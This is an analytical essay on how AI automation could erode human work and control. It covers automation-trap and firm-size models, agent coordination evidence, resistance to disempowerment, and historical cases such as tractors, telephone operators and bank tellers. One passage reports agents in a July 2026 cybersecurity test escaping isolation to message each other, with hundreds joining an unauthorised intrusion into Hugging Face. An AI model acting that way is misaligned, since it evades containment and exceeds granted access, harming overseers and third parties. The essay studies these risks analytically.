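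Suppose there are seven firms, the wage is $100 per task and AI costs $30. Workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30% of what they lose. (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use these proportions in one of their own illustrations.) Automating a task then saves $70 but costs the industry $35 in sales, of which the firm itself loses $5 and its rivals lose $30. Each further task is also harder to automate. Once a firm has automated a share *α* of its work, adapting the next task costs $100 × *α*. The firm therefore continues until it has automated 65% of its tasks, where the next one would cost $65 to adapt and bring in $70 − $5 = $65. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 and stop at 35%. In general, with *k* for how steeply the adapting costs rise, firms choose

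*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*, though (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k* would be best for them all.

The next table applies the model's profit formula to this example. It shows how much one firm's profit changes, averaged over all its tasks, compared with an industry that has not automated anything.

| | The other six automate 35% | The other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +$6.10 | −$2.90 |
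| This firm automates 65% | +$10.60 | +$1.60 |

Each firm earns $4.50 more by automating 65%, whatever the others do. All seven therefore do so, and each gains $1.60 instead of the $6.10 it would have gained if all had held back. Workers' average income falls from $100 to $54.50 per task, instead of to $75.50. A promise to hold back would not help, because each firm would profit from breaking it.

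Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare several policies and find that only a tax on each automated task removes the problem completely. In the example, a $30 tax makes each firm pay for the sales its rivals lose when it automates, and all the firms stop automating at 35%. Retraining helps partly, because displaced workers who find good jobs keep spending. Giving workers a share of profits also helps partly, but no firm gains by offering it alone. A universal basic income raises living standards but doesn't change what a firm saves by automating one more task. A profit tax takes the same fraction of profits however much a firm automates, so the firm's best choice stays the same. Agreements between firms work fully only if every firm joins and none can cheat.

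The tax would need to be higher if AI produced more per task than a person, because firms would then also automate to take customers from one another. A country that introduced the tax alone might drive automation abroad.

The trap also depends on displaced workers losing income. If they moved into better-paid jobs, *η* would exceed 1 and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this has often happened eventually, but they cite evidence that the displaced workers themselves suffered large and lasting losses. The assumption that owners spend nothing in the industry matters less. If they spent half their profits there, firms in the example would still automate about 61% of their tasks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs have not yet reached the scale at which falling profits would reveal the trap, so the model identifies a danger without showing that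 firms are already in it.

Oversight may involve a similar trap. An insurer that stops reviewing claims keeps all the savings, while much of the harm from having fewer people who understand insurance falls on others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also cite Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's finding that motivating people to check AI well becomes prohibitively expensive for firms as the AI becomes more reliable. The analogy is loose, because lost influence does not eventually appear in companies' accounts as lost sales do, and a government would struggle to set a tax on it.

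### How the two routes feed each other

Competition would leave the insurer less time to consider all this. Suppose a new company offers cheaper home insurance and employs no claims handlers. The old insurer's board now has to cut costs, and an obvious way to start is by cutting the handlers who review the software's payments. Even if the new company wins few customers, it has pushed the old one into delegating more, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

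Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model shows a similar effect. In their example, each firm would automate 52.5% of its tasks if there were two firms and 65% if there were seven, because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales as the number of firms grows. New entrants can therefore make existing firms automate more, even if the entrants gain no special advantage from AI. But the prospect of automation can also keep entrants out. In a version of the model where tasks cost nothing to adapt, one more firm could cause the whole industry to automate fully, eliminating the profits that attracted it, so that firm stays out if entry is expensive enough.

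The prospect of competition from AI may erode human skills before that competition arrives. Kulveit and colleagues describe how firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to make worthless. The insurer might cancel its training scheme because it expects to need few claims handlers in five years. Five years later, it would have few capable handlers and would seem to need the software even more.

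These changes also make the insurer easier to replace. When it had 200 experienced handlers, a new company would have needed years to build a similar team. Once software handles the claims, a new company can rent the same software from the same supplier. The insurer still has its licence, its reputation and its records of past claims, though the supplier may have copies of the records. If customers already deal only with software, they have little reason to stay when another company offers the same service for less.

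Delegation can also protect a firm. An insurer that automates early may match the new company's prices and keep its customers, who already know its name. Where licences are hard to get, this may keep rivals out for many years, and the insurer would survive as an organisation that people own but barely run. In a more open market, it might survive its current competitor but lose the skills that would set it apart from later ones.

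### Whether resistance would stop the process

In the account so far, every reaction makes the next delegation more likely. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with Kasirzadeh, for including only this reinforcing kind of feedback. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. In society it could come from strikes, elections, riots or new laws, and Jedlička thinks any realistic scenario has to include them.

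Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI. He notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He also expects countries to take different paths, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. People might even act because they expect advanced AI, and so prevent the future they fear.

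The history of the British monarchy supports his view that people rarely lose power without a fight. The king still formally approves every act of Parliament, much as the claims director signs her statement, but Parliament did not gain its power through unnoticed delegation alone. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II was deposed.

Kulveit and colleagues consider how one part of society might restrain another, but they argue that these restraints could fail because pressure spreads between systems. A company that profits from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, to weaken the laws and attitudes that might limit it. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Jedlička is therefore wrong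 if he means that Kulveit and colleagues overlooked restraint, but he is right that they say little about organised conflict and never work through a case in which it changes the outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues' point about spreading pressure also supports part of his case, because they hold that the links between systems have no built-in tendency to help or harm people. Companies can use their wealth to change the law, but voters can also use the law to change how companies behave. The Hollywood writers, for example, turned a dispute about their craft into contract terms that bound the studios. The six-step argument doesn't show that harmful pressures must spread more easily than helpful ones.

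The way resistance gets its strength supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The writers could pressure the studios because the studios still needed their scripts. If software could have supplied the scripts, a strike would have cost the studios much less. But employers who need workers do not always give in. The Luddites' employers needed plenty of human labour, and Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a brief direct effect.

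Davidson is more hopeful, because a gradual process gives people time to understand what is happening and respond, with AI's help. But the insurer's customers never had an obvious moment to protest, because no office closed when default approval began and the director's signature looked the same. Jedlička himself allows that disempowerment could continue for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it. By then, people might have much less work to withhold, so the chances of resistance depend heavily on how quickly firms stop needing their labor.

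## A model in which human work disappears slowly by one route and suddenly by the other

How quickly firms stop needing people may depend on the route they take. *Organizing Intelligence*, by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) of Google DeepMind, presents an economic model that contains both routes and gives an example of each. In the first, a firm that combines people and AI gives up its human specialists little by little as the AI becomes more skilled. This within-firm displacement resembles incremental modification. In the second, firms staffed by people keep all their workers until AI-only firms can undercut them, and then the human-staffed firms all close. This between-firm displacement resembles replacement.

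### What sets the size of a firm

The model scores every worker, whether a person or a copy of an AI system, on competence (skill at particular tasks) and coordination (the ability to work well with others). More competent workers raise a firm's output at any size, while workers who coordinate better let the firm grow larger before its size becomes a burden.

The example economy has 14 people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers score the reverse. All twelve specialists score 0.75 for coordination. The other two people are coordinators, who score 1 at each task but 0.97 for coordination.

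Every firm needs both coding and writing, so its competence, *L*, is the harmonic mean of its average scores at the two tasks, which stays low if either score is low. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each task, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this gain "mosaic intelligence". It allows a team of people to beat an AI that is better than any one of them alone.

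A firm with *m* workers and average coordination *ȳ* produces, per worker,

*F*/*m* = *L* × e<sup>*φm*/(1 + *m*)</sup> × (1 + *m*)<sup>*ȳ*</sup> × 1/(1 + *m*), with *φ* = 7/4.

The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first as the firm grows and then levels off. The next term is what workers gain by building on their colleagues' work. The last is the output lost by spreading each person's attention over more colleagues. If *ȳ* is below 1, this loss eventually outweighs the gains, and output per worker starts to fall.

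The best size is where one more worker would leave output per worker unchanged. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives *φ*/(1 + *m*)² = (1 − *ȳ*)/(1 + *m*), and therefore

*m*\* = *φ*/(1 − *ȳ*) − 1.

Competence does not appear in the formula for the best firm size, *m*\*, so greater skill alone does not make the best firm larger. For the specialists, *m*\* = 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6, so the twelve of them do best in two firms of three coders and three writers. Each worker then produces 5 × e<sup>1.5</sup> × 7<sup>−0.25</sup>, or about 13.8 units, compared with 12.2 in a pair of one coder and one writer and 13.2 in a single firm of all twelve.

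A coordinator who joins one of these firms raises its best size to seven and its total output from about 83 to 91. She is the weakest worker at both tasks, so a test of individual skill would not measure what she adds to the firm.

AI enters as copies of a single model. Each copy costs 1 to run, and firms can run as many as they like, whereas the supply of people is fixed. Anyone can start a firm with any mix of people and copies, so new firms enter until none can make a profit. People who do not work in these firms have an outside option, such as other work or free time, worth 1 in both transitions below, so a person never costs less than a copy. Firms sell in a very large market and in a niche market limited to 200 units.

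### A mixed firm gives up its specialists gradually

In the first transition, AI has a coordination score of 0.96 throughout, while its skill at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. At the start, one firm supplies the niche market with about 6.4 AI copies and 4.58 specialists. (The model allows fractions of a worker.) A balanced group of specialists is more skilled than the AI, with an average of 5, but coordinates less well. The firm therefore gains skill and loses coordination when it employs more of them. If *θ* is the AI's skill, the best mix satisfies

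(5 − *θ*)/*L* = (0.96 − 0.75) × ln(1 + *m*).

The left side is the proportional gain in skill from using slightly more specialists, and the right side is the proportional loss from poorer coordination. With eleven members, the loss is about 0.52. At an AI skill of 3, the gain for a firm with no specialists is 2/3, or about 0.67, so the firm does better by hiring some. Each specialist raises *L* and makes the next less valuable, until gain and loss are equal at 4.58 specialists. As the AI improves, this number falls.

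| AI skill | Specialists in the firm | AI copies in the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 4.58 | 6.4 |
| 3.15 | 2.39 | 8.5 |
| 3.30 | 0 | 10.7 |

Near 3.30, even the first specialist adds no more in skill than the firm loses in coordination, and the firm becomes AI-only. The firm's size hardly changes along the way. Wages stay at 1 throughout, because the specialists already earn no more than their outside option.

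According to an appendix to the paper, this path begins after AI has already driven human-only firms out of the niche market. By then, more than seven of the twelve specialists and both coordinators have no work in either market. The gradual decline therefore follows an earlier replacement and covers only the people the mixed firm still found useful.

### Human firms close all at once

In the second transition, AI skill stays at 4 while AI coordination rises from 0.80 to 1.04. At first, all twelve specialists work in firms that also use AI. As AI coordination approaches 0.85, the specialists move into human-only firms of six, which still produce 13.8 units per worker.

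The same formula gives the output of an AI-only firm. At a coordination of 0.80, its best size is 7.75 copies, each producing 4 × e<sup>1.55</sup> × 8.75<sup>−0.20</sup>, or about 12.2 units. At 0.85, the best size is 10.7 copies, each producing about 13.7 units. Competition between AI-only firms pushes the price down to their cost, so a human-only firm can pay each worker at most 13.8 divided by the output of one copy. The table applies this calculation to several levels of coordination.

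| AI coordination | Output per AI copy | Most a human-only firm can pay | Specialists with work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 12.2 | 1.13 | 12 |
| 0.82 | 12.8 | 1.08 | 12 |
| 0.84 | 13.4 | 1.03 | 12 |
| 0.85 | 13.7 | 1.005 | 12 |
| 0.86 | 14.1 | 0.98 | 0 |

AI output per copy grows by about 2.5% between 0.85 and 0.86, much as it did between 0.84 and 0.85. But at 0.852 it overtakes the human firms' output per worker. Human firms can then no longer pay a wage of 1, and all twelve specialists leave. Until then, their wages fall smoothly from 1.14 towards 1 while the number of jobs stays the same, so anyone watching only employment would have no warning.

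The drop is so complete partly because the twelve specialists are equally valuable and so share one break-even point. If human-only firms instead ranged from 12.5 to 15 units per worker, they would, by the same formula, close one after another as AI coordination rose from about 0.81 to 0.885. Total employment would fall more smoothly, though everyone at a given firm would still lose their job at the same time.

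Imas and colleagues also prove a more general result for an economy with one type of person. Displacement is gradual if people and AI produce more together than in separate firms, for instance because each is good at something the other does badly. It is sudden if they produce more in separate firms. This can happen when the more skilled type of worker also coordinates better, because adding the other type then lowers the firm's scores on both. As AI improves, an economy could move from the first condition to the second, so unemployment could rise slowly for a time and then jump.

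### When AI coordination passes 1

The best size for an AI-only firm grows rapidly as coordination approaches 1, from 34 copies at 0.95 to 174 at 0.99. Above 1 there is no best size, because each copy always produces more in a larger firm. Imas and colleagues call AI with this property "supercooperative". At a coordination of 1.05, doubling a very large firm's output takes only about 94% more copies, so the larger firm can undercut two firms half its size.

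They prove that this changes the structure of large markets. If AI coordination is below 1, each firm's share of total output shrinks towards zero as the market grows. If it is above 1, firms about as large as the market itself come to produce almost all output. Patel expected AI-only firms to grow far beyond the size of today's companies, and the model gives a condition under which he would be right. A small improvement in coordination, from just below 1 to just above it, could reorganise an industry even if much larger gains in skill had not.

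But a giant AI-only firm would not necessarily displace everyone. Its advantage depends on selling in large volumes, so human firms can survive in small markets. Imas and colleagues also expect regulation, limited capacity, rigid supply contracts and competition between AI providers to prevent one firm from taking over everything.

### How well AI agents coordinate today

Imas and colleagues judge that current AI systems match or beat people at many tasks but are still fairly poor at coordinating. Much of their evidence comes from tests of AI agents working in teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, which agents could split into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On planning tasks in which each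 step depended on earlier ones, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work.

These tests gave a team the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member had less computing power. In the model, a firm that adds a copy also pays for that copy's computing power, so the planning results do not directly measure the model's coordination score. The results also come from AI models available in late 2025. Imas and colleagues call for tests that keep the computing power per copy fixed and measure how output grows with the number of copies.

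*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compares AI agents with human groups. Ringelmann's rope-pulling data showed that each person contributes less as a group grows. According to the curve the paper fits to his data, eight people pull about as hard as three would separately. Eight AI agents debating difficult test questions achieve only as much as 1.0 to 1.3 separate agents. But debating agents all work on the same question, so this result is weak evidence of how well agents could divide up a large project.

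Toby Ord's estimate, which Imas and colleagues cite, is the closest evidence to the model's own measure. He found that the output of a team of agents grows roughly as the team's size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. In the model, that power is the coordination score for a large firm. The estimate is well below 1, but it ignores the value of finishing sooner, which is a main reason to use many agents. It is also below the 0.75 that Imas and colleagues assign to human specialists, though they chose that number for illustration.

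Even companies that run thousands of agents on open mathematical problems find coordination difficult. Noam Brown of OpenAI attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to single agents that can work for longer. The working paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* sorts the failures in 1,642 records of agent teams into the basic problems that human organisations also face. This gives some support for measuring people and AI on the same scale.

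One of the examples Imas and colleagues use could also support the opposite conclusion. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages and posted 70,000 of them. Of these agents, 700 took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown of coordination because the agents did not do their assigned work, yet hundreds of agents did act together. The model's single score combines how well agents work with one another and how well they serve the firm's purpose. Assessing human control requires measuring these separately, because agents that work well together but serve the firm's purpose badly would be especially hard to stop.

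### What the examples leave out

Much depends on the lowest pay people will accept. Imas and colleagues also examine four kinds of AI in the same economy when the outside option is worth only 0.25.

| AI skill | AI coordination | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | People with work (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
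| 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | about 13 |
| 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

All twelve specialists keep their work in every case, even when AI is better than every person at both tasks and at coordination, but their wages fall by more than 90%. Coordinators earn more than specialists when AI is skilled but coordinates poorly, because they make each copy of the AI more productive. They lose their work when AI can work without their help.

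A lower outside option would change the sudden transition too. If the twelve specialists would accept 0.25, human-only firms could continue well past the point where they closed under the higher outside option. With AI skill at 4, they could still pay about 0.60 just before AI coordination passed 1. In the model, employment therefore drops suddenly only where people would rather leave than accept lower pay.

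"Gradual" and "sudden" describe how human work changes as AI improves, but the model doesn't specify how quickly AI improves. If AI coordination took ten years to rise from 0.80 to 0.85, wages at human firms would fall for ten years before the firms closed. If AI skill rose from 3 to 3.3 in a month, the mixed firm would lose its specialists within that month. The model also leaves out adjustment costs. Real firms have leases, licences, notice periods and loyal customers, so a closure that is instant in the model could take years.

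The model also doesn't follow particular organisations over time. It calculates the best set of firms for each level of AI ability, so the mixed firm with 2.39 specialists could be the earlier firm after layoffs or a new competitor that drove it out of business. The first would be modification and the second replacement, by the test used to separate the two routes. Within-firm displacement is therefore only a rough match for incremental modification.

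The model also leaves out strikes, voting and lobbying, so it cannot settle Jedlička's argument with Kulveit and colleagues about resistance. It concerns employment, which is different from control. The owners of an AI-only firm might still direct it, and the specialists in a mixed firm might be following instructions from software. The loss of work still matters for control, because a firm that needs no workers has one less reason to consider what people want. Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not empirical forecasts.

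### What task-based models miss

Economists more often study automation one task at a time. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) divides production into tasks that either people or machines can perform. When machines take over a task from people, the resulting displacement effect always lowers the labour share, and can reduce the demand for workers even when productivity rises. New tasks at which people have an advantage produce an opposing reinstatement effect.

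In the United States, these effects roughly cancelled out between 1947 and 1987, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that over the following three decades displacement was faster, especially in manufacturing, and reinstatement was weaker.

Imas and colleagues show that their model reduces to a standard task-based model if workers can spend their time on whichever tasks suit them best and firm size has no effect. Two firms of six then produce as much as one firm of twelve. Total output and the division of tasks between people and machines match that model's, as do wages once machines do any of the work.

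In this special case, however, it makes no difference which firm performs which task. A task-based model might predict that software will assess loan applications while people visit borrowers, but not whether this will happen at the old bank or at a new lender that has replaced it. Economists can therefore use such a model to estimate how much work people lose, but not whether they lose it through modification or replacement.

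Putting coordination back also changes when people lose their work. With one type of person, and where displacement is gradual, firms stop employing people once

(best human productivity relative to AI) + (human − AI coordination) × ln(1 + *m*\*) ≤ (outside option)/(cost of an AI copy),

where *m*\* is the best size of an AI-only firm. In one of the paper's examples, AI is twice as productive as people at every task, so the first term is 0.5. The right side is 0.6. Judged on tasks alone, people would have no work. But human coordination is 0.95 and AI coordination starts at 0.80, which adds 0.14 and brings the left side to 0.64. People therefore stay until AI coordination reaches about 0.88. This could help explain why AI that does well on tests of individual tasks has not displaced more workers.

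Imas and colleagues keep the list of skills fixed, so their model leaves out the new kinds of work behind the reinstatement effect. If AI created tasks that people did better, human employment could recover after either transition.

### Labour's share when computing power can do all essential work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) uses a task-based model to study what happens in the long run if AI can perform every task, given enough computing power. He calls a task a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and maintaining infrastructure may be examples. He calls other tasks supplementary. For example, the economy might grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of live performance.

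As computing power grows, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck, because a fixed supply of human work would otherwise hold back growth. People can still do some of this work and may keep some supplementary tasks to themselves. But nobody will pay a person more than computers would cost for the same work. Wages therefore stop rising with the economy, while output keeps growing with computing power.

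Let *H* be the computing power needed to reproduce everything that people do, and let *Q* be the computing power the economy has. Labour's share of income can then be no higher than

*H*/(*Q* + *H*).

If *H* and *Q* are both 100, the limit is 50%. It falls to 10% when *Q* is 900 and to 1% when *Q* is 9,900, and it approaches zero as *Q* grows without bound. This result concerns the distant future. Restrepo uses a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could perform 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, and puts a single human brain at 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>. On those figures, all human brains together still had thousands of times the capacity of all computers.

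A falling share need not make workers poorer. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because workers could otherwise set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This assumes that the zone would not have to compete with the AI economy for land, energy or other scarce resources. He thinks AI would help expand the supply of these resources, which would limit the problem. The argument would fail under the absolute disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy.

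Even if wages held up, most income would go to the owners of computing power. In *Discussion*, their comments on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) write that AI could make economic growth independent of human labour. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but in the future he imagines, their absence would go unnoticed. He suggests spreading the income more widely through a universal income or by treating computing power as a public resource.

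Restrepo's account of the transition also weakens the link between route and speed. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only when they can afford to, and people move out of it gradually. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, employment in a task falls as soon as AI can do it. That sudden loss could happen inside firms that survive.

Scarce computing power could also slow replacement. Imas and colleagues assume that firms can run any number of AI copies at a fixed price of 1. If chips were scarce, new AI-only firms would bid up that price as they expanded. At a price of 1.1, human-only firms in the sudden example could still pay their workers more than 1 when AI coordination reached 0.86. These firms would close only as fast as the supply of computing power allowed AI-only firms to grow.

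## What past technology substitutions show

Imas and colleagues' model includes both routes but no timeline. Earlier technologies can show how long such changes have taken. American farmers took about a generation to replace horses with tractors, the telephone company AT&T took most of a century to stop connecting calls by hand, and a London trading floor lost its dominance in German bond futures within months.

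### The usual shape of a substitution

A new technology often spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users switch. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, described this S-shaped path with one equation, which fitted data from a wide variety of substitutions. Let *f* be the new technology's share of the market. They assumed that its proportional growth depends on how much of the old technology remains:

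(1/*f*) × d*f*/d*t* = *b*(1 − *f*).

At a share of 1%, the new technology grows at almost the full rate *b*. At 90%, it grows at a tenth of that rate. Rearranging and integrating gives

ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *b*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>),

where *t*<sub>0</sub> is the date on which the share reaches half. The quantity *f*/(1 − *f*) is the ratio of new to old, and it grows by the same percentage every year.

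The time between two shares is the difference between their values on the left side, divided by *b*. The ratio of new to old is 1/9 at a share of 10% and 9 at a share of 90%, so that rise takes (ln 9 − ln 1/9)/*b*, or 4.39/*b* years. At 1% the ratio is 1/99, so the rise from 1% to 10% takes (ln 11)/*b*, or 2.40/*b* years. The rise from 1% to 10% therefore takes more than half as long as the rise from 10% to 90%, and during that first rise at least nine-tenths of the market still uses the old technology.

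### Horses and tractors

American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. By 1960 fewer than 3 million draft animals remained. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) estimates the share of available farm horsepower that came from tractors in each decade. The table compares these estimates with a Fisher–Pry curve fitted to them.

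| Year | Tractors' share of horsepower | ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) | Share on the fitted curve | Farms with a tractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 10.8% | −2.11 | 12% | 3.6% |
| 1930 | 40.0% | −0.41 | 34% | 13.5% |
| 1940 | 64.8% | 0.61 | 66% | 23.1% |
| 1950 | 87.7% | 1.96 | 88% | 46.9% |
| 1960 | 96.6% | 3.35 | 97% | 72.3% (1959) |

The best straight line through the logarithms has a slope *b* of about 0.133 a year. Tractors therefore took 4.39/0.133, or about 33 years, to go from 10% to 90% of farm horsepower, roughly from 1918 to 1951. On the same curve, tractors reached 1% in 1900, 18 years before they reached 10%. That date is probably too early, since only six firms made tractors even in 1905, so the real climb from 1% to 10% was probably faster.

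The last column shows that the share of farms with a tractor lagged behind tractors' share of horsepower. In 1940 tractors supplied almost two-thirds of the horsepower, but fewer than a quarter of farms had one, because large farms bought them first. Tractors supplied half the horsepower more than fifteen years before half of farms had one.

The number of working horses and mules would also have been misleading, because it peaked at 20.7 million in 1923, when breeders were already cutting back sharply. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one. When the price is lower than the cost, it is cheaper to buy an existing horse than to breed a new one. The ratio of price to cost and the breeding rate fell together in the early 1920s, more than ten years before tractors supplied half of farm power.

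Low prices also helped keep horses in use. In real terms, a grown horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915, and feed also became cheaper. Studies comparing the costs of horses and tractors therefore found little difference. Olmstead and Rhode argue that this was a temporary phase in which horse prices had adjusted to the competition. Similarly, in Imas and colleagues' sudden transition, human firms keep all their workers for a time because wages fall.

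The Fisher–Pry curve fits tractors well, but it is a poor guide to whether a substitution will happen, because researchers usually fit it to technologies they already know succeeded. A technology that reached a 3% share and then stalled could have looked just like the tractor up to that point.

### Which organisations survive

The curve also doesn't show what happens to the organisations that used the old technology. Most farmers who bought a tractor kept their horses for a while, and in 1940 about four-fifths of farms with tractors still had draft animals. Early tractors could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, introduced in 1924, could do both, and rubber tyres later made tractors better at hauling. By the early 1940s most farms could manage without horses. The tractor had changed these farms from within, but it also helped one family work more land. Olmstead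 and Rhode calculate that without the tractor there would have been at least 956,000 more farms in 1960.

*Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways* (Geels and Schot, 2007) offers a theory of when an innovation replaces an existing system and when the system absorbs it. The paper calls the existing system a "regime", meaning an established way of meeting some need, including its firms, equipment, regulations and habits. Innovations develop in niches, small markets that shelter them from full competition. Wars, migration and other outside events can put the regime under pressure. Of the four paths the paper describes, technological substitution resembles replacement and reconfiguration resembles incremental modification.

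| | Technological substitution | Reconfiguration |
|---|---|---|
| How the innovation relates to the old system | It competes with the system | It fits into the system as an addition or a new part |
| What sets off the change | Strong outside pressure when the innovation is ready | A local problem that the innovation can solve |
| What happens next | The innovation wins the main market, and other arrangements adapt to it | Each new part makes further changes possible, until the basic design is different |
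| Who usually survives | Newcomers, often at the expense of established firms | Established organisations, while their suppliers compete |

The steamship is an example of substitution. Steamships were used on rivers, in harbours and for mail until emigration to America and the opening of the Suez Canal in 1869 gave them larger markets. Sailing-ship builders added masts and sails to compete, but steamships displaced their vessels between 1870 and 1890, and the builders failed to switch to iron and steam.

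The American factory is their example of reconfiguration. Factories had used one steam engine to drive all their machines through shafts and belts. Some then bought electric motors, which supplied 5% of factory power in 1899 and 25% in 1909. Once each machine had its own motor, engineers could arrange them in the order of the work. Ford combined this layout with assembly lines and interchangeable parts to create mass production. No single invention caused the change, and many manufacturers survived it.

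Geels and Schot expect reconfiguration mainly where many technologies have to work together, as in hospitals, shops and farms. They consider an innovation ready for substitution once its design has settled, powerful backers have joined, its price and performance are improving, and its niches make up more than 5% of the market. They also think one path can turn into another. If pressure builds slowly, established organisations may adopt new parts for years and still lose to a newcomer.

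Their categories describe whole industries, so they match the two routes only roughly. A hospital system could reconfigure itself while individual hospitals closed.

### AT&T's operators

AT&T went on using human operators for decades after an inventor patented a machine for connecting telephone calls. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, date the invention to March 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island off California, on 4 June 1978, eighty-nine years after the invention and almost fifty-nine after the first dial telephones.

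AT&T seemed to have good reason to automate quickly. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up more than half its workforce. It had money, capable managers and its own equipment factories. Company records show that it was testing automatic switching in the 1900s and already understood the limits of manual switching. There are about 500,000 possible connections among 1,000 subscribers, but about 5 billion among 100,000. As cities grew, AT&T needed ever more operators and its service got worse.

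Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the early delay to the operators' work being an "integral task", meaning one that interacts with all the others. The company had designed its equipment, prices, accounts, billing and customer service around people who connected calls by hand. A machine that took over only the connecting would not have fit with these other activities. By contrast, a household could replace hand-washing with a washing machine and change little else. Feigenbaum and Gross mention fraud detection as a current use of AI that can be added to an existing process.

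This makes AT&T an awkward example of reconfiguration. Geels and Schot describe organisations that adopt a convenient new part and discover its wider consequences later, but AT&T had to adapt both its business and the machines before automation was worth starting.

AT&T needed several more decades to automate switching even after it knew how. Automation saved the most in large cities, where manual switching became complicated fastest, and little in a village with a few dozen telephones. The company therefore began with large markets and reached smaller ones as the technology improved or the markets grew. The Depression and the Second World War also caused delays, but Feigenbaum and Gross consider them too short to explain the whole lag.

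AT&T was also a regulated monopoly for most of the century. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that this did not weaken its reasons to automate, because regulators let it earn a return on new equipment. But a monopoly does not risk losing customers to a rival while it reorganises. The case is therefore good evidence of how slowly a large organisation may change its core work when no rival can replace it, but weaker evidence of how slowly it would change under competition.

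*Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), by the same two economists, compares what happened to telephone operators, most of them young women, in cities that automated at different times between 1920 and 1940. Ten years after their city automated, women who had been operators at the time were more likely than similar women to have stopped working or to be in lower-paid occupations. Later groups of young women had far fewer operator jobs to apply for, but they were as likely to be employed as before, because offices needed more secretaries and clerks, and restaurants and other services needed more staff.

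### Cash machines, phones and the bank branch

Bank tellers are the usual example of workers whose jobs survived automation. The University of Michigan puts their number in the United States at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010, while cash machines spread across the country. *Toil and Technology* (2015), by the economist James Bessen, gives the best-known explanation. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. Because each branch cost less to run, banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The total number of tellers in urban branches therefore fell by only about 7% (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling the bank's services.

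Public figures still use the story of ATMs and bank tellers to reassure people about AI. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes AI and jobs as "still in an ATM phase". The word "phase" leaves open what comes next, and teller employment did later fall. By the early 2020s the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted fewer than 400,000 tellers.

In *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, Oks (2026) argues that replacing workers takes more than automating their tasks. Cash machines took over one of a teller's tasks, but branches still needed people to do the others. Banking apps let customers pay bills, move money and deposit cheques without visiting a branch, so the apps could replace tellers even if they were no better at a teller's job.

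Cash machines and mobile banking both modified the bank under the test that separates the two routes, since the same company held the customer's account throughout. A bank's managers might reasonably have called both changes "going digital", but cash machines only modified the branch, while mobile banking replaced it by making it unnecessary.

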